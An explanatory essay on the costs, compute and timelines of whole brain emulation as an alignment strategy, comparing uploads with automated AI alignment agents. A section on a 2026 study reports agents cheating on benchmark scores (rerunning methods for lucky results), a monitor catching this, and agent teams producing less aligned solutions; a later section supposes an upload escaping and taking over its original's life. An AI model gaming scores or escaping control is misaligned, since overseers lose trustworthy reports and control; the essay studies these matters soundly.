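Nobody knows which row applies. The memo suggests that a million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule, but that a hundred million or more might be needed if the rules depend heavily on context. Suppose researchers test 300 types of neuron with 20 input patterns, at 10 time points, under 5 chemical conditions, and repeat everything 10 times. That takes 3 million measurements, or about $300 million at $100 each. If they instead test every combination of four neuromodulators at five levels each, the 5 conditions become 625 and the total rises to 375 million measurements, which would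 cost roughly $19–38 billion at the memo's rates.

A predictor could be very useful here if it learned to fill in most of the combinations from a well-chosen few. It could also suggest which experiment to do next. But it couldn't make neurons mature faster, and somebody would still have to test its predictions on neurons outside its training data.

Molecular simulations could in principle replace some of the cultures. The memo cites a 2025 study in which Bartol and colleagues used about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds of one enzyme's activity in a single dendritic spine. The memo estimates that a simulation long and detailed enough to study plasticity would cost between $20,000 and $2 million. Each simulation would show the whole course of the change, so it might be worth 10 to 100 physical experiments, but the experiments still look cheaper today. Better algorithms could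 make simulations cheaper than experiments, so simulation is one of the few ways that AI might reduce the laboratory work on learning rather than just organise it. The simulations would still depend on measured reaction rates and could leave out a molecule that nobody knew mattered.

### Organoids as a test bed

Researchers also can't use isolated neurons to test whether a rule works in a living circuit. They might be able to use organoids, the small pieces of human brain tissue in davidad's plan. Organoids can be thin enough to see through, so researchers can record every neuron before scanning the tissue. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad said the technology for this already existed, but he knew of nobody who was really trying to upload an organoid. Neuroscientists tend to treat organoids as stand-ins for human brains, not as things worth emulating in their own right.

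The dialogue focuses on reproducing an organoid's activity, but a similar experiment could test a learning rule. Researchers would record many organoids for several days while stimulating them, then fix and scan them. They would fit the rule to some organoids and check whether it predicted the changes in activity and the final synapse sizes in the others. They still couldn't scan any synapse twice, but they would have a record of activity in the neurons it connects from before the scan.

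However, researchers can check little about an organoid beyond its activity. The dialogue's participants pointed out that researchers can test whether a worm remembers where it used to find food, but an organoid isn't doing anything in particular. Rhythmic activity is a weak test, because almost any neural circuit with feedback produces it. Some of the brain's processes may also depend on signals from distant regions, and researchers would have to identify and imitate those signals.

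Lisa Thiergart raised the possibility of engineering organoids to make scanning easier, for instance by making important parts of the synapse fluorescent. Davidad thought this might help at first, but he was wary because the organoids are supposed to test methods for unmodified human brains. He would also spend money on growing organoids with a wider range of human cell types. Even a good range of cells wouldn't reproduce the sleep, hormones and years of experience that affect learning in an adult, so a rule that worked in organoids could still fail in an uploaded researcher.

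## Estimates of how far AI could shorten the work

How much time AI could save depends on which parts of an emulation project it can speed up and how long the rest would take. Neurons, for example, take months to mature in a dish however good the software is, and other parts of the project are just as hard to speed up.

### What AI could speed up first

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad ranked five kinds of work by how soon AI could speed them up:

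1. **Image analysis.** Software has already taken over most of the tracing of neurons.
2. **Modelling a nervous system's activity from its wiring.** Davidad thought this needed more built-in structure than deep learning usually has, but wasn't far off.
3. **Steering the microscope.** Software would direct the beam or lenses to wherever the next measurement is likely to reveal most. Imaging would then need fewer electrons or photons, so it would go faster or take less hardware.
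4. **Designing the equipment.** This includes the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue.
5. **Running the factories.** Somebody has to plan how to make the microscopes cheaply, then manage breakdowns, repairs and spare parts.

The order has held up so far. AI systems now write programs that forecast a zebrafish's neural activity. This is a start on the second item, though the forecasts don't yet use the fish's wiring. The later items matter more for the budget. When davidad listed ten projects he would start with $1 billion, only one was a machine-learning team. Most of the others involved physical work, such as labelling proteins or designing robotic assembly lines for microscopes.

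Sandberg pointed to a harder problem that isn't on the list, which is finding out what biology a model is missing. Suppose researchers record living tissue, scan it and simulate it, and the simulation disagrees with the recording. They would check for mistakes in the simulator, then the scan, then the recording. If all three look sound, the model is probably missing something about the biology. AI assistants could run the checks in parallel, but Sandberg thought that identifying the missing biology took a deep understanding of the field, and in 2023 he saw no evidence that AI agents below human level could help with it. He suggested looking for experiments that estimate how many unknown factors there are before anyone knows what they are. Physicists have done something similar by using the amounts of light elements left over from the early universe to limit which particles can exist.

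The dialogue's host replied that automating the routine checks would still help a lot. A team that has to ask what it is missing a few times a week might then ask a few times a day. That seems right for simulations, but not when each new attempt needs tissue that takes months to grow.

### Davidad's microscope calculation

Davidad's main cost estimate assumes expansion microscopy, because he expects to need labels on many proteins. He worked it out in the dialogue like this:

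- The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cm³.
- Expanding it 11-fold in each dimension multiplies the volume by 1,331, to about 1.9 m³.
- A light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin layer of tissue at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres per second, or 10⁻¹⁴ m³.
- The scan therefore takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds, or about 6 million microscope-years.
- Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
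- At $200,000 each, the microscopes cost $120 billion.

This leaves out research and running costs, which helps to explain why davidad's figure for the whole project was about $500 billion.

At one microscope per square metre, the project's 600,000 microscopes would need slightly more floor space than Tesla's Nevada factory. The participants imagined starting with six microscopes and growing tenfold at each stage, which would take five stages. Even at one stage a year, the full set wouldn't be running for five years.

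Mass production would lower the price of the microscopes. One participant assumed that each doubling of total production cuts the price by 20%. After 19 doublings, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. That estimate is too low if $200,000 is the price of a model already in production. If manufacturers had already made 600 of them, only ten doublings would remain, and the last microscopes would cost about $21,000 each.

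AI might save more money by making each microscope faster. Doubling the speed would save $60 billion at davidad's price. Speeding up microscopes falls under the third item on his list, and managing a huge fleet of them falls under the fifth.

### The X-ray route

Davidad also estimated the cost of the faster scan that uses synchrotron X-rays. Its voxels are about 300 nanometres across, too coarse to measure synapses in ordinary tissue, so the brain would still need to be expanded to 1.9 m³.

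He took the current speed as 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and assumed research would cut this to 60. At that speed, 1.9 billion cubic millimetres would take about 3,600 years of beam time, which davidad put at 3,000. To finish in ten years, the project would need 300 beamlines, the experimental stations where scientists use a synchrotron's X-rays. At $10 million each, they would cost $3 billion, or $3.6 billion if the beam time is 3,600 years. Neither sum appears to include the accelerators that supply the beams.

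The assumed speed may already have been reached. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached one cubic millimetre per minute and hopes to go about 12 times faster, but it is mapping cells and long-range fibres rather than synapses. Using a similar system on expanded tissue to image synapses has only been proposed in theory.

The low price depends much more on predicting receptor densities from shape, as davidad's "Rosetta stone" is meant to do. If the prediction fails, the project will have spent $3 billion on a map that lacks the receptor data he considers essential. Even if it works, the cost would have to include some expansion microscopy for the labelled samples.

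The dialogue also mentions Logan Collins's far lower estimate of about one year of beam time for the X-ray scan. Davidad attributed roughly a factor of ten of the difference to Collins's coarser images, which might give a rough wiring map but not accurate synapse sizes. He guessed the rest came from optimism about combining several improvements to synchrotrons.

### Why a 2026 estimate is so much lower

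The 2026 memo on emulation and advanced AI estimates that an expansion-microscopy scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $4 billion. The microscopes in this estimate cost about the same as davidad's but work hundreds of times faster.

The memo starts from LICONN, the method tested on mouse cortex in 2025. LICONN covered about 43 cubic micrometres of original tissue per second, whereas davidad's 10,000 cubic micrometres of expanded tissue per second correspond to only 7.5 of original tissue. The memo assumes that better optics would make LICONN another 56 times faster, and it uses a smaller brain volume, 1,200 cm³. These three differences multiply to about 370 (5.7 × 56 × 1.17), which accounts for the whole gap between 6 million microscope-years and 16,000.

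The two prices are also based on different timescales, since Davidad's microscopes would take ten years and the memo's only one. The table converts five estimates to a ten-year timescale, using prices from the dialogue, the memo and Zanichelli and colleagues. The costs are for the instruments alone and are based on them lasting all ten years. If they wear out in three to five, the costs would be two or three times as high.

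| Method | Original tissue covered per second (µm³) | Instrument-years for a human brain | Instruments for a ten-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, davidad's inputs | 7.5 | 6 million | $120 billion |
| Expansion, LICONN as tested | 43 | 900,000 | $18–45 billion |
| Expansion, LICONN with faster optics | 2,400 | 16,000 | $0.3–0.4 billion |
| Electron microscopes with 91 beams | 200 | 190,000 | $10–190 billion |
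| X-rays on expanded tissue, davidad's inputs | 12,500 | 3,600 | $3.6 billion |

The third row describes a microscope that doesn't exist yet. Its speed comes from ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet system that records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe ExA-SPIM's resolution as far too low for tracing every neuron. In tissue expanded fourfold, it can separate details 250 nanometres apart sideways and 750 in depth. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would bring these down to about 60 and 190 nanometres, still three or four times coarser than LICONN. A new lens is in development, but if the extra sharpness slowed imaging, much of the saving would disappear.

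The $4 billion also pays for only one round of imaging. At the memo's four to six labelled proteins per round, measuring 24 would take four to six rounds and cost $16–24 billion for a one-year scan. The memo also estimates that the images would fill 10 exabytes even after 100-fold compression and cost $2.4 billion a year to store at current cloud prices.

### The electron-microscope figure

The memo's estimate for electron microscopes is based on a statement that 20 machines took roughly four years to scan a mouse brain. That figure is a projection, and no one has mapped a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need about four years if they ran day and night at 200 million voxels per second, the top of their range for sustained speed. At 100 million, the bottom of the range, the scan would take eight years.

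The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report gave a similar estimate. As Schons describes it, 20 microscopes would run for about five years, or 100 microscope-years rather than 80. The similarity is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both figures are projections.

A project led by the Allen Institute suggests that the work could go more slowly. It aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Scaling up the project's plan in proportion gives about 100 microscopes, because the whole brain is about 50 times the planned volume. But the team also has to develop its methods during those five years, so later scans should be quicker.

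The memo multiplies the mouse figure by 2,400 to get about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a higher estimate of 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. Under either estimate, even perfect image analysis would leave an enormous amount of imaging to do.

### Tissue, cells and animals

Preparing tissue for expansion microscopy takes four to five days, most of it spent waiting for chemical reactions. The memo estimates 1.5 hours of hands-on work for each cubic millimetre, which comes to 1.8 million hours for a human brain, or a year's work for about 900 people.

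Robots could do much of this, and some already help with individual steps. GridTape, for example, automates the handling of thin sections for electron microscopy. But according to the memo, custom robots for a human brain would cost billions of dollars, about as much as the workers they would replace. Robots may therefore help more by working around the clock and making fewer mistakes than by saving money.

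AI also can't make chemicals soak into tissue faster. The memo's plan cuts the brain into 1-millimetre cubes, whereas current expansion methods usually work on sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick. Diffusion time rises roughly with the square of thickness, so if a stain takes four hours to penetrate a 50-micrometre section, it could take about two months to penetrate a 1-millimetre cube. Using 50-micrometre sections would avoid the wait but create 20 times as many layers to cut and realign, and every cut risks losing tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion microscopy at close to the scale of a human brain, and that distortion and inconsistency between batches remain unsolved.

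Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers discovered afterwards that they should have labelled another protein, they couldn't go back and do it. They would want to test the whole process on mice first, probably several times. AI could analyse each trial immediately, but it couldn't make a living mouse age or learn any faster. An emulated mouse might live through a month in a few days, but researchers would still have to wait a month to see whether the real mouse behaved the same way.

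The experiments on learning rules have a similar delay, because each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature regardless of the budget.

### What Amdahl's law implies

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

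Even if *s* is infinite, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). In the Wellcome estimate, mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging. If AI made the other 12 years of work instantaneous, the project would still take five years, so it would be only 3.4 times faster. Costs would fall much further. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading makes up over 95% of the cost of mapping a brain with electron microscopes, so free proofreading would make a map at least 20 times cheaper.

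Unlike chemistry or cell growth, imaging goes faster with more equipment. A hundred microscopes could do the Wellcome project's imaging in one year instead of five. With enough money, the schedule would depend mainly on steps that must happen in order and each take a fixed time.

The memo applies this reasoning to a world that has human-level AI and soon develops superintelligence. It assumes that image analysis would take essentially no effort and that experiment design would be far better than today's. Researchers would still need some initial results on how neurons behave before they could usefully test the method on mice, and the mouse tests would have to succeed before they scanned a person. The memo estimates that the work would take at least about six months and could easily take more than twelve.

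Suppose one batch of neurons takes three months to grow and test, one complete mouse trial takes two, and the human scan takes one. If everything works the first time, the total is six months. A second batch of neurons and two more mouse trials would bring it to 13 months. These trials would be very short by the standards of biology, and a cautious team might want to test the method on monkeys as well.

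The six-month figure also looks optimistic for its budget of about $10 billion. At $250,000 each, that money buys 40,000 microscopes, which would need almost five months to complete 16,000 microscope-years of scanning. The budget covers a one- or two-month scan only if microscopes cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, which the memo assumes by counting only the cost of parts. According to the memo, manufacturers currently make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds per year. Someone would therefore have to build microscope factories first, and davidad expected AI to take over that kind of work last.

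### Forecasts of the first human emulation

The forecasts vary mostly because forecasters assume different kinds of AI. Davidad hoped for human uploads before 2040, assuming unlimited funding and AI that helped only with particular tasks.

In 2026, Schons gave a later date. He expects a well-validated emulation of a very small brain, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, in three to eight years. He guesses that, if that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. The human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving as late as the 2090s.

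His budget for a human emulation looks low. In the same essay, he extrapolates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so those prices would have to fall for an emulation to cost tens of billions. He is also forecasting a generic human brain built from many people's data, so an emulation of a particular alignment researcher would presumably come later.

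Schons already assumes that AI will automate nearly all proofreading. He doubts that further gains will multiply through the rest of the project, because dozens of its steps depend on earlier ones and can fail. Many also involve skills that people learn through years of hands-on training. If we take his forecast for a human emulation as 22 years, AI would have to cut that time by about 77% to deliver one in five years. Cutting it by half would bring the date forward to about 2037, but AI image analysis alone is unlikely to save even that much.

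Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that uploading probably wouldn't happen within the first five to ten years of powerful AI. The memo's estimate of roughly a year is far shorter, but it is mostly an estimate of how fast the work could go if superintelligent AI did the thinking and all the equipment could be bought. It doesn't allow much time for regulators, suppliers or public opposition, any of which could delay a project that requires killing a volunteer or obtaining a suitable preserved brain.

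The memo's author thinks human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten years and that nobody is likely to have scanned a human brain by then. The year of work he estimates would therefore start at about the point when an uploading project was supposed to have finished. His estimate shows how much the physical steps would delay a superintelligence, but it can't be used as a schedule for people working with a non-agentic predictor.

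The memo also argues that preparing early would save very little time. Its guess is that if human-level AI were ten years away, the field's progress in the meantime would shorten the later project by only about two months, because the AI could redo most of the intellectual work. A limited predictor couldn't redo that work and would have to learn from experiments that people had already finished, so for the uploading proposal, early measurements of receptors, neurons and living animals could save years.

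## Estimates of the speed, cost and output of emulated researchers

If scientists finish an emulation, its value to alignment will depend on how fast it thinks and what each hour of thinking costs. In the example behind the proposal, fifty uploads run at 10,000 times human speed. On current chips, fifty uploads would probably run at one to five times human speed and cost about $2 million an hour.

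### The computing bill

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two simplified brain models. The cruder one uses the same kind of neuron as Shiu's fly. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after use. For a human brain running in real time, the detailed model needs:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷
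- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The synapses make up 98% of the total, so the total also rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Each synapse takes eight operations per time step, with 10,000 steps per second. The total is almost proportional to the number of synapses, which is uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a similar level of detail was 10²², about 700 times higher, presumably in part because they allowed for many more compartments.

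An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind this model needs, so running it in real time would take about 209,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues thought xAI's Colossus, then a cluster of 100,000 H100s, might be enough, but the 2026 memo on emulation and advanced AI points out that their estimate used the chips' peak speed for multiplying large blocks of numbers. A brain simulation can't use that speed because it mostly handles scattered individual synapses.

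### Why memory sets the number of chips

The simplest program updates every synapse at every step, even if nothing is happening there. At 16 bytes per synapse, it has to read 27 exabytes of memory per second (170 trillion × 16 × 10,000). An H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so the job would take 9 million chips.

Most of that reading is unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second on average. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. The memo estimates that this would cut the computing 10- to 50-fold. Storing most of the numbers at half the usual precision would add to the saving.

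Neither trick removes the need to hold every synapse in memory. The 2025 model also leaves out long-term plasticity, so on its own it would give a frozen emulation. The memo estimates that adding plasticity would roughly double the computing and memory needed per synapse. That brings total memory to about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 at the lower precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill roughly 40,000 of them.

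The memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips and optimistic estimate of 10,000 also assume that programmers can delete the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and weak synapses may store some of a person's knowledge.

| Version of the model | H100s for computing | H100s for memory capacity | H100s for memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates every synapse at every step, no learning | 209,000 | 34,000 | 9 million |
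| Event-driven, lower precision, with learning | 5,000 | 40,000 | 8,000–23,000 |
| The same without the weakest synapses | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4,000–13,000 |

The last two traffic figures assume that the program reads and rewrites each synapse once a second, and that scattered access limits the chips to 10–30% of their top reading speed.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai, supports the emphasis on memory, reporting that memory access and communication limit human-scale simulations more than arithmetic does. A commenter on the davidad dialogue used a different method, scaling up from the hardware that runs GPT-4, and estimated that one upload would need 1.2 million A100s (the chip before the H100). The commenter later admitted to overstating the ratio of synapses to GPT-4's weights by a factor of ten. Correcting this gives 120,000 chips, three times the memo's pessimistic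 figure.

Waiting for better chips will help emulation less than it helps most computing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for processing speed, ten for memory bandwidth and fourteen for the links between chips.

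### How fast an emulation could think

The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Every chip has to update its neurons and exchange spikes with the others before any of them can start the next step. They have 100 microseconds to do this at human speed, and 20 at five times human speed.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each simulation step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update all the neurons. More chips would shorten the calculation, at a higher price. But at 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. At 10,000 times, it would last 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels about three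 metres.

The estimate of five times human speed may be slightly too high. In the memo's central case, where neurons fire once a second, the program would move about 4 petabytes of synapse data per second at human speed. At 10–30% efficiency, 20,000 chips can move 6 to 18 petabytes per second, which allows 1.5 to 4.5 times human speed. If neurons fire three times a second, the range falls to 0.5 to 1.5 times human speed. However, signals take a millisecond or more to travel between many distant brain regions, so programmers might not need to synchronise distant chips at every step.

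Existing simulations are much slower than this. The memo mentions one from 2024 that ran at about 1/120 of real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes this simulation, which used 14,012 graphics chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each to simulate 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 119 seconds at 30, so the memo's figure is the slowest of the three results.

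The simulation was also easier than an emulation in several ways. Its time steps were ten times longer, it had less than a third as many synapses as the memo assumes, and those synapses could not change through learning. Lu and colleagues compared the longer step with a much shorter one and found errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one second, which tended to grow over longer runs. But the chips were old, the neurons fired far more often than the memo assumes, and the developers had not designed the software for emulation. The result therefore doesn't rule out human speed, though it means nobody has come close to it.

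### Fifty researchers on a million chips

At 20,000 chips each, fifty emulated researchers would need a million H100s. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $17.5 billion a year. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026, so the project would use about 2.5% of the total.

At one to five times human speed, the fifty emulated researchers would produce 50 to 250 researcher-years per calendar year. The pivotal-task example was based on 500,000, which is 2,000 to 10,000 times as many. Reaching that number at five times human speed would take 100,000 copies and 2 billion chips, which is 20 times the total stock of chips that the same forecast expects by the end of 2027.

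Still, 250 researcher-years would be a lot for this field, which had perhaps 300 full-time technical researchers around 2023. But living experts are much cheaper. At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a living expert costs $400,000 a year, whereas a year of an emulated researcher's life costs $70–350 million, or 175 to 880 times as much. The memo's ratio is lower, at 40 to 200, because it is calculated for an emulation that works every hour of the day. Hiring 250 people for a year would provide the same 250 researcher-years for $100 million, if that many suitable people existed.

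### What would close the gap

Once the synapses are event-driven, simpler neuron models would save a lot of computing. The crudest spiking neurons need somewhere between 90 and 900 times fewer operations than five-compartment neurons. But the synapses would still have to be held in memory, so the emulation would need nearly as many chips, and memory traffic would still limit it to a few times human speed. Simplifying the synapses would help more, but it would be riskier if they store the person's memories.

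Special hardware could put memory and processing in the same place. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of them to match a human brain's neuron count, but more than 1,300 to match its synapses. The commenter who scaled up from GPT-4 guessed that custom hardware might save a factor of ten, but warned that a brain's circuits are too varied for rows of identical components. If the designers built the wrong details into the chips, they would have to make new ones.

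The largest possible saving comes from distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks was 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 14,000 times lower than the starting figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and about 600 times lower than the figure for the memo's event-driven version. A distilled network could also use the fast block multiplication that brain simulations can't, and one H100 at its peak can then do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, a million H100s could supply a million researcher-years a year, twice what the pivotal-task example requires.

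This is a very optimistic bound. Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do the brain's work, and a program could do that work without emulating any particular person. The distilled network would also have to fit into 80 gigabytes, or about one byte for every 2,000 synapses. The memo's author guesses that distilling a few seconds of behaviour would be fairly cheap, but is much less confident about distilling months of someone's developing thoughts. That might require running the full emulation for months to generate training examples, and one subjective year of examples would cost $70–350 million. The result would also be an imitation of the researcher rather than an emulation.

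### Whether extra time would solve alignment

All these estimates treat a researcher-year as equally useful whoever does the work. But two commenters on the davidad dialogue disagreed about whether a century of ordinary research would solve alignment or end in a fatal non-solution. Someone asked the commenter who predicted a non-solution whether the prediction covered just today's researchers in general or also the most careful tenth of them, and what would happen with many copies of Yudkowsky. Someone else asked whether the prediction assumed that people would definitely build superhuman AI after the hundred years.

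An organisation could upload its most careful researcher and copy that person fifty times, which no employer can do by hiring. But the copies would have the same blind spots, at least at first, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. A group that knows it has failed can ask to extend the deadline, so the pessimist's outcome is fatal only if the group wrongly believes it has succeeded, or if somebody builds the AI regardless.

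*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about sped-up thought, starts with a fictional room in which a year passes for every day outside. Researchers locked inside couldn't order a missing part, email another scientist or hear from an outsider that their approach was crazy. The essay predicts that academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would mostly waste it. It argues that emulations would avoid most of these problems because they could use the internet, switch to another task while they waited, or slow down to normal speed. They also wouldn't age, so one emulation could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its career.

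The strongest argument for speed is that some thinking can't be divided among people. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, 250 people won't finish it 250 times sooner, and each newcomer has to learn what the first person already knows. One fast thinker can keep the whole problem in mind. This advantage is modest at five times human speed. A six-month lead over rivals would give each upload two and a half years of thought, which might be enough to finish a promising idea but probably not to found a new science. The slower speed does make it easier to get outside criticism. If a living colleague takes a day to reply, the upload experiences a five-day wait, rather than the decades it would experience at far higher speeds.

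Experiments further reduce the value of thinking faster. Suppose a fifth of a research project is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who thinks five times faster finishes the project 2.8 times sooner, and one who thinks 10,000 times faster finishes only 5 times sooner. The limits of current chips therefore make such a project take less than twice as long. The full 2,000-fold difference in speed applies only to research that is pure thought, where mistakes are hardest to notice and the pessimist's non-solution is most likely.

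Yudkowsky has suggested that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, would probably be enough to build a safe system. If he is right, building one is possible in principle. But people learn which ideas work partly by trying them, so researchers who thought for a century without running many trials might write a much worse textbook.

### AI systems as rival researchers

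When davidad discussed his plan in 2023, emulated researchers had little competition from AI systems. By late 2026, AI systems were doing some alignment research by themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and other faults in language models with minimal human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

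The most thorough test came out in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix in small language models, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The experiment worked like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on one failure.
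2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data.
4. The agents trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. They read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

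(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

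Twenty-eight human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison is uneven, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans only 20%, but the 20% is the average human result. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

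In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most relevant result for alignment, because the hard problem is making a system safe when it is more capable than its overseers. However, the capability difference was small (156 against 158 on a general index), and the score came from the same automated audit whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

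The study has other weaknesses. Instruction-following got worse in all ten main experiments, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the ability check was too coarse to reject those methods. Anthropic's own models did the research, watched for cheating and judged the audits. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Anthropic has also found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is worrying for anyone planning to run thousands of agents.

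The biggest limit is that the agents need a score to improve, and failures that are too new or too rare have no benchmark to provide one. Nobody has shown that the agents can do conceptual research that people find hard to check, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to it.

Even so, agents are far cheaper than uploads. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so the $2 million an hour for fifty uploads would pay for 500,000 agents, or about 330,000 if each also rented a $2-an-hour chip for its experiments. An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a good researcher's, and most of the agents would probably repeat each other's ideas. But uploads seem unlikely to compete on problems where results can be scored reliably.

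### What a human copy would add

To test whether human judgement helped the agents, Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human advice about which training method to try seems to add little. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should instead choose or build the benchmarks, let the agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

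A copy of a very good researcher could notice dangers that nobody has measured yet, or recognise when a high score is misleading. It could also judge conceptual arguments from AI systems that people don't fully trust. An upload is best suited to this last job, provided it keeps the original's values. The memo's author doubts, though, that a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because developers can already inspect and test language models extensively and will have put far more work into making them safe.

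Living researchers can do all of this too, and Chen and colleagues paid theirs $150 an hour. Uploading would add something only if a few people were much better at this kind of judgement than anyone else and AI systems produced more work than those people could check. Fifty copies of the best of them, each running at five times human speed, could then check up to 250 times as much work as the original. Before spending $17.5 billion a year, an organisation would want to know whether it could train other people to check the work about as well.

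## Arguments about fidelity, dangerous by-products and timing

AI agents already do some alignment research far more cheaply than uploads could, so the case for uploading now depends mostly on trust. Supporters think a copy of a decent person would be decent too. Some critics doubt that the copy would stay decent, and others think the research would do harm long before it produced one.

### Whether a copy would keep the person's values

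A 2025 post on LessWrong, which describes alignment as "just mind uploading with more steps", gives the most direct argument for trusting a copy. The weak version of its central claim, which the author calls "upload sufficiency", is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, so even an all-powerful one would protect that person. The strong version is that near-perfect alignment is possible and a copy could act purely on what the original wanted before the upload. The author is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong one holds for some people but not others.

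The support for this is mostly introspection. The author imagines being the copy and doesn't expect to turn against the original, even when running much faster. But the post also lists exceptions. A copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life. Running 10,000 times faster than everything else might drive it insane. These exceptions are worryingly similar to Arbital's example, in which fifty researchers run at exactly that speed to solve a single problem.

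Upload sufficiency also concerns loyalty to one person, whereas the proposal needs uploads that are safe for everybody. The post rejects the idea of shared "human values" and argues only for aligning a system with an individual. One commenter objected that some people with a perfectly loyal superintelligence would be as dangerous as any misaligned AI. The author replied that more than ten people should be uploaded, so that the others could band together against a dangerous one. That is sensible, but it rules out the cheap option of making fifty copies of the most careful researcher.

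The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether the copy would be faithful to begin with. Small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, so the memo suggests that uploading might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

Colleagues would soon notice an upload like that, but they might miss one that reasoned brilliantly while caring slightly less about other people, particularly if they had adjusted it until its work was good.

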